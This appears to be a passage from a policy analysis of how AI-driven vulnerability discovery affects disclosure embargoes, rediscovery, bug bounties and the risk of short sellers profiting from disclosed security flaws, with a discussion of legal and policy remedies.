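Chainguard's early release is harder to judge by this standard. Lorenc gave one of the reasons Space Rogue accepts, but the foundation disputed the evidence for it. Space Rogue cites the release as an example of an embargo going wrong and notes that CISA officials publicly criticised it.

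Details of flaws were leaking early before AI made flaws easier to find. In 2008 a security firm accidentally published details of a flaw in the internet's address system 13 days after the patches shipped, although the finder had begged other researchers not to speculate. In 2018 the embargo on the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre ended six days early. There is no sign that AI played a part in November's blog post. AI makes the problem worse mainly by increasing the number of flaws whose disclosure must be coordinated and the number of people who know about each one.

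### Two AI systems, one flaw

Firmware is the first software a computer runs when it is switched on, and most hardware makers build theirs from EDK II, a free body of code. A critical flaw was in that code for 18 years. Google's firmware security team found it in May 2026 with a system based on Google's Gemini models, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). In early September an unreleased Anthropic model found it independently, working from the code alone. The project that maintains EDK II published the flaw on 22 October and rated its severity 9.5 out of 10.

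People had overlooked the flaw since 2008, and then two companies found it about four months apart. Models at both companies probably became good enough to spot it at around the same time, which is a better explanation than coincidence. If so, anyone else with a similar model could have found it too.

Anthropic's model also wrote a fix and tests for it, which the company's researchers verified. But nobody had been responsible for that part of the code since mid-2023, and a fix to EDK II reaches a server only when the server's maker includes it in an update. Those updates were still arriving in December. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach affected machines.

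### How long a finding stays secret

Other flaws have also been reported by more than one party. A human researcher reported one of the 12 OpenSSL flaws 33 days after AISLE did, and OpenAI reported the PHP flaw 38 days after Calif. These examples can't show how often this happens, because flaws found by only one team are less likely to be written about.

VulnCheck's figures are broader but messier. Between early September and early November, the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Garrity had warned that the longer findings sit, the more likely someone else is to find and fix them first. Part of the rise is probably due to Anthropic updating the ledger in occasional large batches. The duplicates are 4.4% of all candidates, but people have not examined most of the candidates. If every duplicate is among the 7,349 findings that Anthropic has made public,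 duplicates make up about 23% of the public findings.

The rate matters a great deal when choosing a deadline. The table shows the chance that someone else has found a flaw, assuming the chance of discovery is the same each month.

| Chance of rediscovery each month | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 72% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 99% |

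If the chance that someone else finds the same flaw is 1% a month, cutting a deadline from 90 days to 30 barely reduces that risk and gives the maker two fewer months to fix the flaw. At 30% a month, someone else will probably find it before a 90-day embargo ends. The second finder may be another honest researcher, as in the OpenSSL case, but the first finder usually can't tell.

Anthropic said it was shortening its own deadlines mainly because of rediscovery, which it said it was seeing more often as models improved, though it published no rate. It also noted that the old rules assumed fixes would be written at human speed, whereas models can now help write them. From January 2027 it will aim to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer has not replied after 15 days, down from 30. After a patch comes out, it will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45.

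Shorter disclosure deadlines suit browsers, which update themselves, much better than server firmware. Google's discovery of the EDK II flaw stayed private for about five months, and a 30-day limit would have exposed servers before their makers had a fix to offer. Anthropic's policy therefore allows more time for software that is hard to update. But a longer embargo also gives other people more time to find the flaw, so secrecy is least reliable for the products that take longest to fix.

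## Does cheap discovery make disclosure timed for profit a growing threat?

The threat from disclosure timed for profit is probably growing, but from a very low starting point. AI makes flaws easier to find, but the difficulty of finding them does not seem to have stopped many people from trading on them. Thousands of researchers already had flaws they could have traded on, and almost none are known to have done so. False and exaggerated reports may increase faster than real ones, because AI makes them easy to write and investors can't check them quickly.

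The argument that disclosure timed for profit is a growing threat depends on five claims: that serious flaws in listed companies' products have become cheap to find, that a finder can take a short position without anyone noticing, that the share price falls when the flaw becomes public, that publication before a fix harms users, and that the law does not deter people who would do this.

A harmful case requires all five conditions to hold for the same flaw, so a large change in one may not change the number of cases much. As an invented example, suppose outsiders find 10,000 serious flaws a year and one leads to a harmful case. If AI multiplies the flaws by ten, but weaker price reactions make each flaw a fifth as likely to be worth trading on, there would be two cases a year. If someone else reports the flaw first half the time, there would be one again. Counts of AI-found flaws therefore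 can't show on their own whether the threat is growing.

### Finding a serious flaw

AI has changed this step the most. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed a collection of more than 50,000 sources on what AI systems have done with real software. They concluded that AI agents could find, prove and patch flaws without human help by October 2025. Within months, models that anyone can download could find and prove flaws with similar independence. A lab that restricts its best model can therefore delay the spread of this ability, but probably not for long.

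However, much of the evidence concerns open-source projects with no share price, such as curl, OpenSSL, PHP and the Linux kernel. Many listed companies keep their code private or run it on their own servers, where testing without permission may be a crime.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) has better evidence on large companies. It compares 13 US organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview early, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, with Chinese technology companies that Anthropic's terms exclude. The organisations with access more than doubled their disclosures, each publishing about 36 more flaws a month. So their products contained many undiscovered flaws. But the companies were searching their own code with a model that outsiders could not use, and an outsider would presumably have found fewer.

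Flaws were already plentiful before AI. Mosk reports that about 7,200 outside people and teams received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. Yet the public record from 2016 to 2025 contains one clear case of short-and-disclose, St. Jude, and one suspected case, AMD. Some finders may have traded quietly, but most evidently lacked the money or the inclination, or thought the trade would be unprofitable. Cheaper discovery lowers the cost of research but does little else to remove these obstacles.

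### Taking a position unnoticed

AI has not changed what brokers and regulators record about a bet against a company, and there is little evidence on how often they notice a suspicious one. In September 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission filed settled charges against Ryan Squillante, an investment firm's head of equity trading, over about $217,000 in alleged insider gains (SEC, 2025), so the authorities do pursue fairly small sums. But Squillante allegedly learned the news through his job, which gave investigators a connection between him and the companies that an independent finder of a flaw would not have. The three teams that found unusual trading before breaches could not identify the traders.

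Cheaper research has an indirect effect, because a smaller short position can recover its cost. With an average fall in the share price, recovering $1 million of research costs takes a $167 million position, which would be hard to hide. Recovering $10,000 takes only about $1.7 million, though borrowing costs would still make a typical flaw a poor trade.

### What the share price does

Routine announcements may already have weakened investors' reaction to flaws since the main price study, and the surge in announcements in 2026 could weaken it further. Curl's maintainers confirmed 87 flaws through their bug bounty between April 2019 and January 2026. By November, they had confirmed 81 in 2026.

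Investors might instead start to worry about companies that cannot keep up with repairs, or about flaws that AI has found and nobody has published. Bitcoin's fall after the December encryption warning suggests that the second worry can move a price, though bitcoin is a poor guide to company shares.

A recent case of short selling offers a little evidence about what frightens investors. AMD's shares fell almost 8% on 19 November 2026, erasing about $67 billion of market value. That day Hunterbrook Media disclosed a short position in AMD and alleged risks in the company's Chinese business relationships, and AMD denied the allegations, according to International Business Times' *AMD Shares Tumble 7% After Short Seller Questions China Ties* (2026). Phillips (2026), in *AMD Just Plunged Almost 8%, Lost $67 Billion and Kept Falling*, points to two other causes: investors selling AMD to buy Anthropic,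 and a reversal in the wider market.

In 2018, by contrast, AMD's shares rose about 1% on the day Viceroy predicted that security flaws would bankrupt the company. The two days are not strictly comparable, but a ban on selling to China would cut a chipmaker's revenue directly, while a flaw does so only if customers leave before it is fixed.

### What early publication does to users

AI has probably made this worse, because a hint can now be enough to find a flaw, as in the PHP case. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), a post on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes an open-source maintainer who knew only roughly what an unpublished flaw was about. His AI agents found it early enough that he could have exploited it well before the public patch.

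The figures on actual attacks are less clear. Lbath and colleagues examined a decade of public records and found no noticeable change in the time between disclosure and attack, even though disclosures more than doubled in 2026. Geenens (2026), in *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge*, cites much more alarming figures from the Zero Day Clock project. In those figures, attackers first used a flaw an average of 21.5 days after disclosure in 2025, but eight hours before disclosure by July 2026.

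Geenens works for Radware, which sells security products, but the bigger problem is that an average taken in July 2026 cannot include attacks that will come in 2027 on flaws published in 2026. Leaving out these slow attacks lowers the average. The 2025 average is less affected because more time has passed. Some of the apparent speed-up may be real, but the two averages don't show how much.

Mosk found that, at the companies with Mythos, the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws did not change, however. If a company discloses two and a half times as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the share falls by 60%. Mosk's result is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers much, but weaker evidence that companies found the dangerous flaws before attackers did.

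It also provides little evidence about hostile disclosure, because makers usually publish their own flaws together with a fix. Even then, a patch for ordinary office software can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines, according to earlier research that Lbath and colleagues cite. If a short seller publishes a flaw before a fix exists, the machines also stay exposed while the maker writes one.

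Publishing a flaw early is sometimes reasonable. Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public from the day they are reported, according to *Scrutinize our assessments* by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to act, but the maintainers alone could no longer cope with the private reports. They still keep serious flaws secret. The harm from a short seller's report therefore depends heavily on the flaw's severity, and the flaws most likely to move a share price are the serious ones that curl would keep private.

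### Whether the law deters anyone

An independent finder who publishes a real flaw and is honest about her position is probably still acting lawfully in the United States. Levine's early comment that the trade had "the advantage of not being blatantly illegal" still fits. But the risk has grown for a short seller who covers quickly or hides her position, because the jury in the Left case convicted him without proof that his research was false.

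Legal risk has also risen for people who learn about flaws in confidence. In 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat, a drug company employee, liable for insider trading. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the SEC alleged that he learned his employer was about to be bought and then bought options in a similar company. The same reasoning could apply to someone who learns under embargo of a flaw in one company's software and bets against another company that relies on it.

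Because of AI, each embargo on a security flaw now covers more finders and suppliers. It is easier to argue that these people owe a duty of secrecy than that a lone researcher does. So the law now deters people inside embargoes more strongly, while its effect on people outside them has barely changed.

### Why the practice might grow

More people now have flaws they could use for profit. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg reported that curl was receiving security reports four to five times as fast as in 2024. Most reporters had never sent the project anything before. Otto reported his flaw privately, but other newcomers may not follow security researchers' customs about whom to tell.

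Researchers may also find it harder to earn money in the usual ways. Mosk found that outside researchers who had worked only on the code of companies that received Mythos reported 57% fewer flaws in that code after the launch, presumably because the companies were finding the flaws themselves. Curl no longer pays for reports. Researchers who lose bounty income have more reason to consider a short seller's offer. So far, though, the researchers in Mosk's study have stayed in the bounty market, reporting about two and a half times as many flaws as before in other companies' products.

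A short seller doesn't need to find a buyer for the flaw or build the reliable exploit that a broker would want. A ransomware group has to break in, negotiate with the victim and hide the payment, each of which is a crime, while a short seller only has to convince investors. Some people who would never rob a company might regard shorting its stock as ordinary investing.

Slow repairs also make it easier to justify disclosing a flaw without first telling the manufacturer. Bone could justify bypassing St. Jude only by citing other people's ignored reports. With thousands of AI-found flaws waiting for patches, a finder may soon be able to cite ignored reports of her own.

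### Competition from other finders and from makers

Shorting a company's stock before disclosing a flaw in its product works only if the flaw is still secret. If someone else reports it first, the company can release a fix and list the flaw in a routine update.

Before AI, this risk was small. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscovered about 5.7% of secret flaws each year, or roughly 0.5% a month. The rate is almost certainly higher now, but nobody has a good figure. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) describes a small test in which three other models each made 18 attempts across six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded five times, Claude Opus 4.7 once and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, never. GPT-5.5's attempts cost $60.87 in total, or about $12 per success, but it found only three of the six flaws.

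*HoF-Bench* (2026) reports a similar experiment with weaker models. Repeated scans of the same code found more of the known flaws, and dividing the scans among different models found even more, because the models missed different flaws. The researchers gave the models the files that contained the flaws, so searching a whole product would be harder.

In August 2026, tools from Anthropic and OpenAI found no more flaws in curl. Within days AISLE had found six, according to Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. Fort works for AISLE, but the case fits the experiments. A finder today faces much more competition than a few years ago, but can still find flaws that the leading tools miss.

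Competition can also make harm more likely. Geenens argues that attackers who fear rediscovery will use a secret flaw sooner. Short sellers face the same pressure, because someone else could publish the flaw first during a 90-day embargo. The finders who remain in the trade may therefore be less willing to warn the maker.

Short sellers' most important competitors in finding flaws are the products' makers. Cloudflare, which protects millions of websites, found 2,000 flaws in a month with Mythos Preview, according to LSU's *Shaking Pandora's Box*. Its bounty programme had led to only 359 patches since 2014. Mosk found that companies with the model fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, even though there were more of them. Smaller makers without early access to the model have not had the same protection, and many cannot fix flaws that quickly.

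### False and inflated reports

False reports don't require a real flaw, so the threat they pose depends on how easily someone can write a convincing one, not on how easily someone can find flaws. The maintainers of curl have more experience with such reports than almost anyone.

In the first years of curl's bug bounty, more than 15% of reports described real flaws. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people submitted long, plausible AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Stenberg blamed much of this on the bounty payments, because people lost almost nothing by sending a wrong report. He tried requiring reporters to declare their use of AI, but according to LWN, a Linux news site, people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Bans failed because people opened new accounts. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026.

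Other projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Node, did not see the same rise in reports, so curl's experience was unusually bad. Bounty platforms still responded, and *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites Bugcrowd's new rules on AI-generated junk and Cantina's deposits for submissions.

Junk reports then largely disappeared. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them identified real flaws. Ending the bounty may have driven off some of the worst reporters, but the number of reports rose after it ended, and better models are the more likely reason for the improvement.

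Exaggerated reports replaced invented ones as the main problem. In November Anthropic's scanner reported 45 flaws to curl. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counted five genuine flaws, all of low severity, 36 ordinary bugs with no real effect on security, and three reports that were not bugs. The last report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. So 36 of the 41 reports that identified a real problem overstated it.

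A report that exaggerates a real flaw is harder for investors to see through than one that invents a flaw. The company cannot truthfully deny that the flaw exists, and if it calls the flaw minor, it is saying what a company with a serious flaw would also say. St. Jude flatly denied claims that turned out to be largely true, so investors can learn little from a denial.

Investors would also have to judge a short seller's report quickly. Curl's maintainers, who know its code best, needed days to assess the 45 reports, even though many came with working demonstrations. Investors have hours at most and usually get no demonstration. Their best evidence is a private test of the claim by an independent specialist, like the one Trail of Bits did for CTS.

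False content has already moved prices briefly. In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion spread on social media, and the Dow Jones index fell about 80 points in four minutes, according to *AI versus AI in Financial Crimes and Detection* (2024). That was roughly a quarter of one per cent. People near the supposed explosion could see that it had not happened, but nobody can check a claim about a security flaw in a pacemaker just by looking.

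Still, the flood of false reports sent to curl is a poor guide to how many false reports short sellers will publish. A bounty hunter risked nothing by sending one, while a short seller loses money if the price rises and could go to prison if prosecutors show she knew the report was false. Someone who publishes an AI system's claims without checking them might also be liable, since recklessness is enough in most courts.

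A false report also harms different people, mainly investors who sell at the wrong price. It gives attackers no flaw to exploit, though it may lead them to search the product and find a real one.

### The search for a real case

Searches of the web, the news and research papers up to early December 2026 found no public case of a short position paired with a flaw found by AI. The searches did not cover regulators' own websites, so they could have missed an enforcement case that the press ignored. The activist short sellers who made news that autumn were writing about other things. Culper Research had attacked Nvidia over its ties to China, as Hunterbrook had AMD, according to *Meet the short seller that flagged Nvidia's 'significant China problem'* (Hong, 2026).

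The searches also found no regulator, researcher or AI company that names this threat in connection with AI, though people have warned about related problems. Melissa Hathaway's call for urgent action on disclosure, summarised in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), concerns adversaries who exploit flaws before anyone fixes them. The security company ZeroFox comes closest, pointing out that Project Glasswing relies on participants' good faith even though they compete with one another and the model can examine anybody's code. But its concern is commercial rivalry, and a company that knew of a flaw in a rival's code could profit without trading on the stock market.

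Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, about eight months earlier. To help judge how much the lack of known cases since then proves, the table shows the chance of seeing none in eight months at different underlying rates, assuming that cases occur independently and all become public.

| Cases per year | Chance of seeing none in eight months |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (two in ten years, as in 2016–2025) | 88% |
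| 1 | 51% |
| 4 | 7% |
| 12 | 0.03% |

The absence of known cases makes a rate of one a month very unlikely and casts serious doubt on one every three months. But if the rate had risen fivefold, to one a year, there would still have been an even chance of seeing no cases by now. These estimates assume that every case becomes public, which is reasonable for a loud campaign like Muddy Waters's. The absence of known cases is hardly evidence about finders who trade quietly and publish an ordinary advisory.

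Soon after the St. Jude report, Fortune (2016) asked whether short selling on security flaws would catch on and leave flaws unpatched for longer. The practice did not catch on in the following decade, at least in public. People who worry about AI have a better reason to expect growth than anyone had in 2016, but the earlier worry was plausible too.

### Compared with ransomware and espionage

Chainalysis, a company that traces digital currencies, estimated that victims paid ransomware groups about $814 million in 2024. Short sellers would need about $16 billion in positions, all of them successful, to gain that much from 5% falls like the one in St. Jude's shares. The ransom total leaves out the cost of closed hospitals and stopped factories. No attack is known to have resulted from the St. Jude or AMD reports.

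The cost of espionage is harder to estimate. Pesoli and colleagues cite Google's count of 90 zero-days that spies and criminals used in 2025, almost half of them in products made for businesses. Even ten harmful short-and-disclose cases a year would be few beside that. Spies also keep the flaws they use secret for as long as they can. In one older study that Lbath and colleagues cite, zero-day attacks went on for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed the flaw. If a short seller publishes a flaw that spies are already using, she ends the spies' advantage and gives their victims a chance to look for them.

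The average case is therefore likely to do much less harm than a ransomware attack, but the worst case could do far more harm than the average. If someone had published the PHP flaws for profit while the developers were still arguing about the fix, server operators would probably have faced mass attacks with no patch to install.

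## What could make harmful cases rarer?

Fixing flaws faster would probably help most, because it shortens the time that customers are exposed, whatever a short seller does. Changes to securities law could discourage the trade, but the main published proposal would not give makers time to write a fix. AI companies could easily add a rule on trading by people who learn of a flaw before the public does. The disclosure policies of Anthropic and OpenAI contain no such rule.

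### Changing the law

Mitts and Talley think that securities law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act are both poorly suited to this kind of trading, and they considered two small changes. Courts could treat any knowingly unauthorised access as deception under securities law, or let companies recover losses in market value under the Act. They thought the first change was legally risky and the second would be hard to achieve without a new statute. Both apply only where there was unauthorised access, so neither would affect someone who finds a flaw by taking apart a product she bought.

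For the short term, they recommend involving the SEC's investigators from the start of a case. If the investigators find securities fraud, the SEC and prosecutors can pursue it together. If they don't, the SEC withdraws, and prosecutors can still use its findings to bring a computer-crime case. This needs no new law. The drawback is that some honest researchers and short sellers will face an investigation that leads to no charges.

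Their more ambitious idea is a capped allowance. The law would broadly ban trading on secret knowledge of security flaws and breaches, but a trader would keep profits up to a cap, safe from fines and lawsuits, as a kind of bounty for exposing the problem. Beyond the cap she would have to "disclose or abstain", meaning she could not trade again until she had told the company and the market.

Suppose a trader's profit is capped at $2 million for a company worth $10 billion. Share prices fall by an average of 0.6% after a flaw becomes public, so a trader would need a short position of about $333 million to make that much, and the cap would rarely matter for an ordinary flaw. It would matter for a flaw that frightens investors, which is also the kind most likely to put customers in danger.

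A serious weakness of the proposal is that the trader must tell the company and the market but need not tell the company first. A short seller could trade up to the cap, publish without warning the company, and leave customers as exposed as St. Jude's patients were. Lawmakers could fix this by reserving the allowance for finders who had given the company, for example, 30 days' notice.

A ban on trading on security research would still hurt honest short sellers. They can currently trade without limit on their own research into a company's accounts, and courts would have to decide which rule applies to a report that covers both accounts and security. Mitts and Talley admit that the change would be difficult to make under current law.

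### Disclosing positions and payments

A rule could require anyone who publishes a claim about the security of a listed company's products to disclose whether they, or anyone paying them, gain if the shares fall. Muddy Waters did this voluntarily, and EU law already comes close to requiring it.

The United States has parts of such a rule. Paid stock promoters must disclose their payments, but only if the money comes from the company that issued the shares, an underwriter or a dealer, so the requirement doesn't cover a hedge fund's payment to a security firm. In 2023 the SEC also adopted a rule that requires large investors to report their short positions to the agency every month, but in December 2025 it postponed the first reports until 2028. Even then, the SEC would publish only the total for each company, which would not help an investor judge a short seller's report on the morning it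 came out.

In 2020 Mitts and other law professors petitioned the SEC to require short sellers who announce a position to update the announcement when it stops being true. They also asked the SEC to declare that publishing and then covering quickly can be fraud if the seller hides the plan. The Left verdict has since moved US practice in that direction without a new rule.

Disclosing the publisher's financial interest helps investors discount an exaggerated report, but it does nothing for customers, who face the same danger either way. An honest researcher with no position only has to add a sentence saying so. The requirement is harder on a short seller, particularly if she must announce when she closes her position, because other traders can use the information against her.

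### Watching for trades before a disclosure

Regulators can ask brokers which customers traded before news came out, which academics cannot do. The SEC traced Dorozhko's options trades this way. AMD reported unusual trading in its shares in 2018, but no public enforcement case followed.

The main difficulty in checking for unusual trading around disclosures is false alarms. Organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws in June 2026. If a tenth of them affected listed companies, and trading in 5% of those companies looked unusual by chance, regulators would get about 78 false alarms a year at June's rate of disclosure. Both percentages are invented, but there may be less than one real case a year. Regulators would do better to look only at flaws that someone published before a fix existed and that moved the share price.

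Investigators would have more success catching traders who learned of a flaw in confidence, since they can compare the traders' names with a list of those who knew.

Research on breaches conflicts on whether disclosure laws reduce trading by insiders. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2019) describes a study of attacks that companies had kept from investors and that outsiders later discovered. Top officers sold shares before the news came out, but such selling was less likely at companies incorporated in states with stricter disclosure rules. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* found that insiders' trading profits increased after states began to require disclosure. The increase was concentrated at companies with a high risk of a breach and at companies that did not increase their investment after the law passed.

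Both results could hold, because the first study concerns breaches that companies hid and the second concerns trading after a change in the law. A law that forces a company to announce a breach also guarantees that the bad news will become public, and an insider can trade ahead of it. Neither study covers flaws in products or outsiders who find them.

### Shorter deadlines

Disclosure deadlines are voluntary, so a short seller can ignore them. A shorter deadline could still make her more willing to warn the maker, because it leaves less time for someone else to publish the flaw first. But the maker might have a fix ready by the deadline, which is her main reason for not warning it.

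Makers raised other objections when Google's Project Zero consulted them about cutting its deadlines. Silvanovich reports that they worried engineers would fix the flaws with the shortest deadlines first, even if other reported flaws were worse. Some also thought a company that could not meet a deadline might stop trying. Project Zero therefore phased in the cuts over more than a year.

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to delay publishing a flaw's details after a fix comes out. Project Zero used to wait 30 extra days so that customers could install the fix, but it dropped the delay because attackers with AI models can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. It thinks the delay gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details. The delay protects customers only from attackers who cannot work out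 the flaw from the patch, and AI is making that group smaller. But publishing earlier would not make slow customers install the fix any sooner.

A deadline also works only if the finder keeps it, because makers have less reason to hurry if they expect the finder to wait. In June 2026 VulnCheck counted ten flaws that Anthropic had not published even though their 90-day deadlines had passed, and another 168 whose deadlines would pass within a month. Publishing all the flaws on time, however, would have exposed users of unpatched software.

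### Better handling of reports

A short seller loses her best excuse for bypassing a maker if the maker answers reports promptly. Many makers and maintainers do not answer. According to Anthropic, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of its 5,087 reports, or about 71%, by 2 November. Some of the remaining reports were recent, and a maintainer may fix a flaw without replying.

An outside coordinator gives a frustrated finder an alternative to the press or a hedge fund. This costs honest researchers nothing, but someone has to pay the coordinator's staff, and the number of reports is rising fast.

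*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) cites evidence that makers release patches sooner after a flaw becomes public. This supports Bone's claim that pressure works, but a public deadline applies the same pressure and gives the maker time to act before the flaw is disclosed.

### Paying finders

Most of *Merchants of vulnerabilities* is a mathematical model of when a bug bounty benefits a software maker. Rahul Telang, one of its three authors, also co-wrote the main study of how flaws affect share prices. In the model, the maker decides when to release its software and how much to pay for severe and minor flaws. Honest and malicious hackers then race to find the flaws, and only the first to find each flaw gains from it.

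A bounty draws more effort from honest hackers, who therefore find more of the severe flaws first. It also gives the maker control over publication, because it pays only those who report privately. The model has no short sellers, but it includes a cost to the maker when somebody publishes without coordination, so it covers part of the damage a short seller does.

The first effect helps determine how large a bounty is worth paying. In an invented example, a severe flaw would cost the maker $5 million if criminals found it first. A bounty raises the chance that an honest hacker finds it first from 50% to 70%, which saves the maker $1 million on average, before counting the bounty. The maker pays only if the honest hacker is first, so any bounty up to about $1.4 million ($1 million ÷ 0.7) is worthwhile.

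If criminals would also cost customers $20 million that the maker never has to repay, the bounty would be worth up to about $7.1 million to society as a whole, but the maker has no reason to offer that much. Gal-Or and colleagues say they model a maker's profit, not the best policy for society.

Bounties already compete well with short selling for ordinary flaws. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026). To make as much from the average 0.6% fall in share price, a short seller would need a position of almost $29 million, before costs. With a 5% fall like St. Jude's, the position would need to be only about $3.4 million. Larger bounties would therefore do least to stop the trades that are most likely to happen, which are those on flaws that cause large falls.

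Bounty terms can also make trading on a flaw legally riskier, because a finder who promises secrecy in return for payment may owe the maker a duty. But honest researchers who make that promise give up the right to publish, and a maker can use that to bury a report.

AI has made bug bounties more expensive to run. Gal-Or and colleagues point out that AI can help draft fixes faster but can also add to the work of checking reports, as the curl project found.

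Finders could also sell flaws to a buyer other than the maker. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a commercial broker always has an incentive to leak the flaws it buys, because a leak endangers non-subscribers and so persuades them to subscribe. They propose a non-profit buyer whose information would go immediately to those who value it most, who would share its cost, and free to everyone else after a delay.

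In one of their examples, converted into dollars, a flaw costs $100,000 and would stay secret for a year. Two organisations value a full year's protection at $90,000 and $80,000, and two others value it at $26,000 each. The first two pay $50,000 each, and the others get a free copy later. The second organisation will pay only if the protection it would miss by waiting for the free copy is worth at least $50,000 to it. That is 62.5% of a year's protection, so the free copy must come seven and a half months later.

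The delay would leave people exposed for a long time. To pay less, the payers could also understate what the information is worth to them. The paper's final design deals with this but makes the delays longer. The scheme would give a group of paying customers early knowledge of a flaw, as CTS's business did, so it would need a rule against trading.

### The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act

In 2024 the EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in Europe. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026. When a maker learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning to national authorities and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. It must also tell affected users.

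These duties apply only once someone has exploited a flaw, which usually hasn't happened when a short seller publishes. If attackers then used her report to exploit the flaw, customers would hear from the maker within days, and the maker would find it harder to issue a flat denial like St. Jude's while attacks were under way.

The main requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act apply from December 2027. Makers must have a policy for handling reports from finders, fix flaws without delay and supply security updates, usually for at least five years. Serious breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A finder whose report was ignored could then complain to a regulator with the power to punish the maker.

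The Act excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules, so it would cover AMD's processors but not St. Jude's pacemakers. It is too early to judge the Act's effect. Dozens of security specialists warned in 2023 that its reporting system would create a government store of unfixed flaws that would attract hackers. The officials who see the reports will also know which companies are in trouble before investors do.

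### AI companies' rules on the flaws they find

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) cover flaws that the companies find in other people's software. Anthropic's new terms apply to reports from January 2027.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others; 14 more if the maker is making progress | No fixed limit; usually waits for the maker's consent |
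| Attackers already using the flaw | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish without consent |
| Maker does not respond | Brings in a coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline | May publish or tell a government body |
| Check before reporting | A human researcher generally confirms the flaw | A security engineer reviews the report |
| Trading by staff and partners | No rule in the policy | No rule in the policy |

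OpenAI restricts access to the mailing list it uses for these reports, which limits how many of its staff know about a flaw. Either company may also have a separate code of conduct or insider-trading policy that covers such trades, as many companies do. But outsiders can't learn from their disclosure policies whether an employee, or a partner who checks the findings, may bet against an affected company.

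The number of such people is growing. Six outside firms check flaws for Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Wiz, Cloudflare and other partners helped prepare protections before the PHP flaws became public. Most of the software in question is open source and has no share price, but Anthropic's published list includes three high-severity flaws in ClamAV, a virus scanner maintained by Cisco, a listed company.

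Banning everyone who receives an unpublished finding from trading the affected company's shares would cost little and would strengthen the legal duty not to trade, which a vague promise of secrecy leaves uncertain. Freshfields advises companies to define in advance how severe a breach must be to trigger insider-trading controls, and to have the controls start early. AI companies could start them when someone confirms a serious flaw in a listed company's product. The ban would sometimes prevent honest staff from selling shares they already owned, and it would not affect independent finders.

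Anthropic also publishes a ledger that could help investigators. For each finding, it lists a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details, which nobody can practically recover from the code. The project's name stays hidden until the disclosure period ends, when outsiders can check that the details match the code. The ledger can therefore prove that Anthropic had a finding by the day it posted the code, but not who had seen it.

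### Restricting the strongest models

AI companies can also limit who uses their best models to search for flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave access to about 50 organisations, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI verifies and monitors users through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme (Help Net Security, *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them*). Verified users are easier to identify after a suspicious trade, and losing access is a real penalty for a professional.

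Restricting access to AI models that find flaws mostly delays misuse, because models that anyone can download soon catch up. It also disadvantages honest researchers who lack an employer or a track record. Anthropic runs a verification programme that lets security professionals, including open-source maintainers, use Claude with fewer obstacles.

Restrictions on sharing also have drawbacks. In May 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent dangers. Anthropic loosened its terms that month. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for wider sharing.

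Sharing a flaw more widely under embargo protects smaller organisations, but each new party makes a leak more likely, as Moussouris warns. If each party has an independent 1% chance of leaking a flaw, the chance of a leak is about 5% with five parties and 39% with fifty. After the PHP leak, OpenAI published a five-stage plan under which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026). This leaves the decision to the people who have to write the fix, but volunteers may struggle to judge requests for early notice from dozens of companies.

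### Fixing flaws faster

When a short seller publishes without warning, customers remain exposed until the maker writes a fix and they install it. Suppose the fix takes 80 days to write and 30 to install. If AI helps the maker write it in 10 days, the exposure falls from 110 days to 40. If customers also install it in 5 days, the exposure falls to 15 days, and at a constant daily risk of attack, the harm would be 86% lower. This would happen without any change in the short seller's behavior, which is legal in this example.

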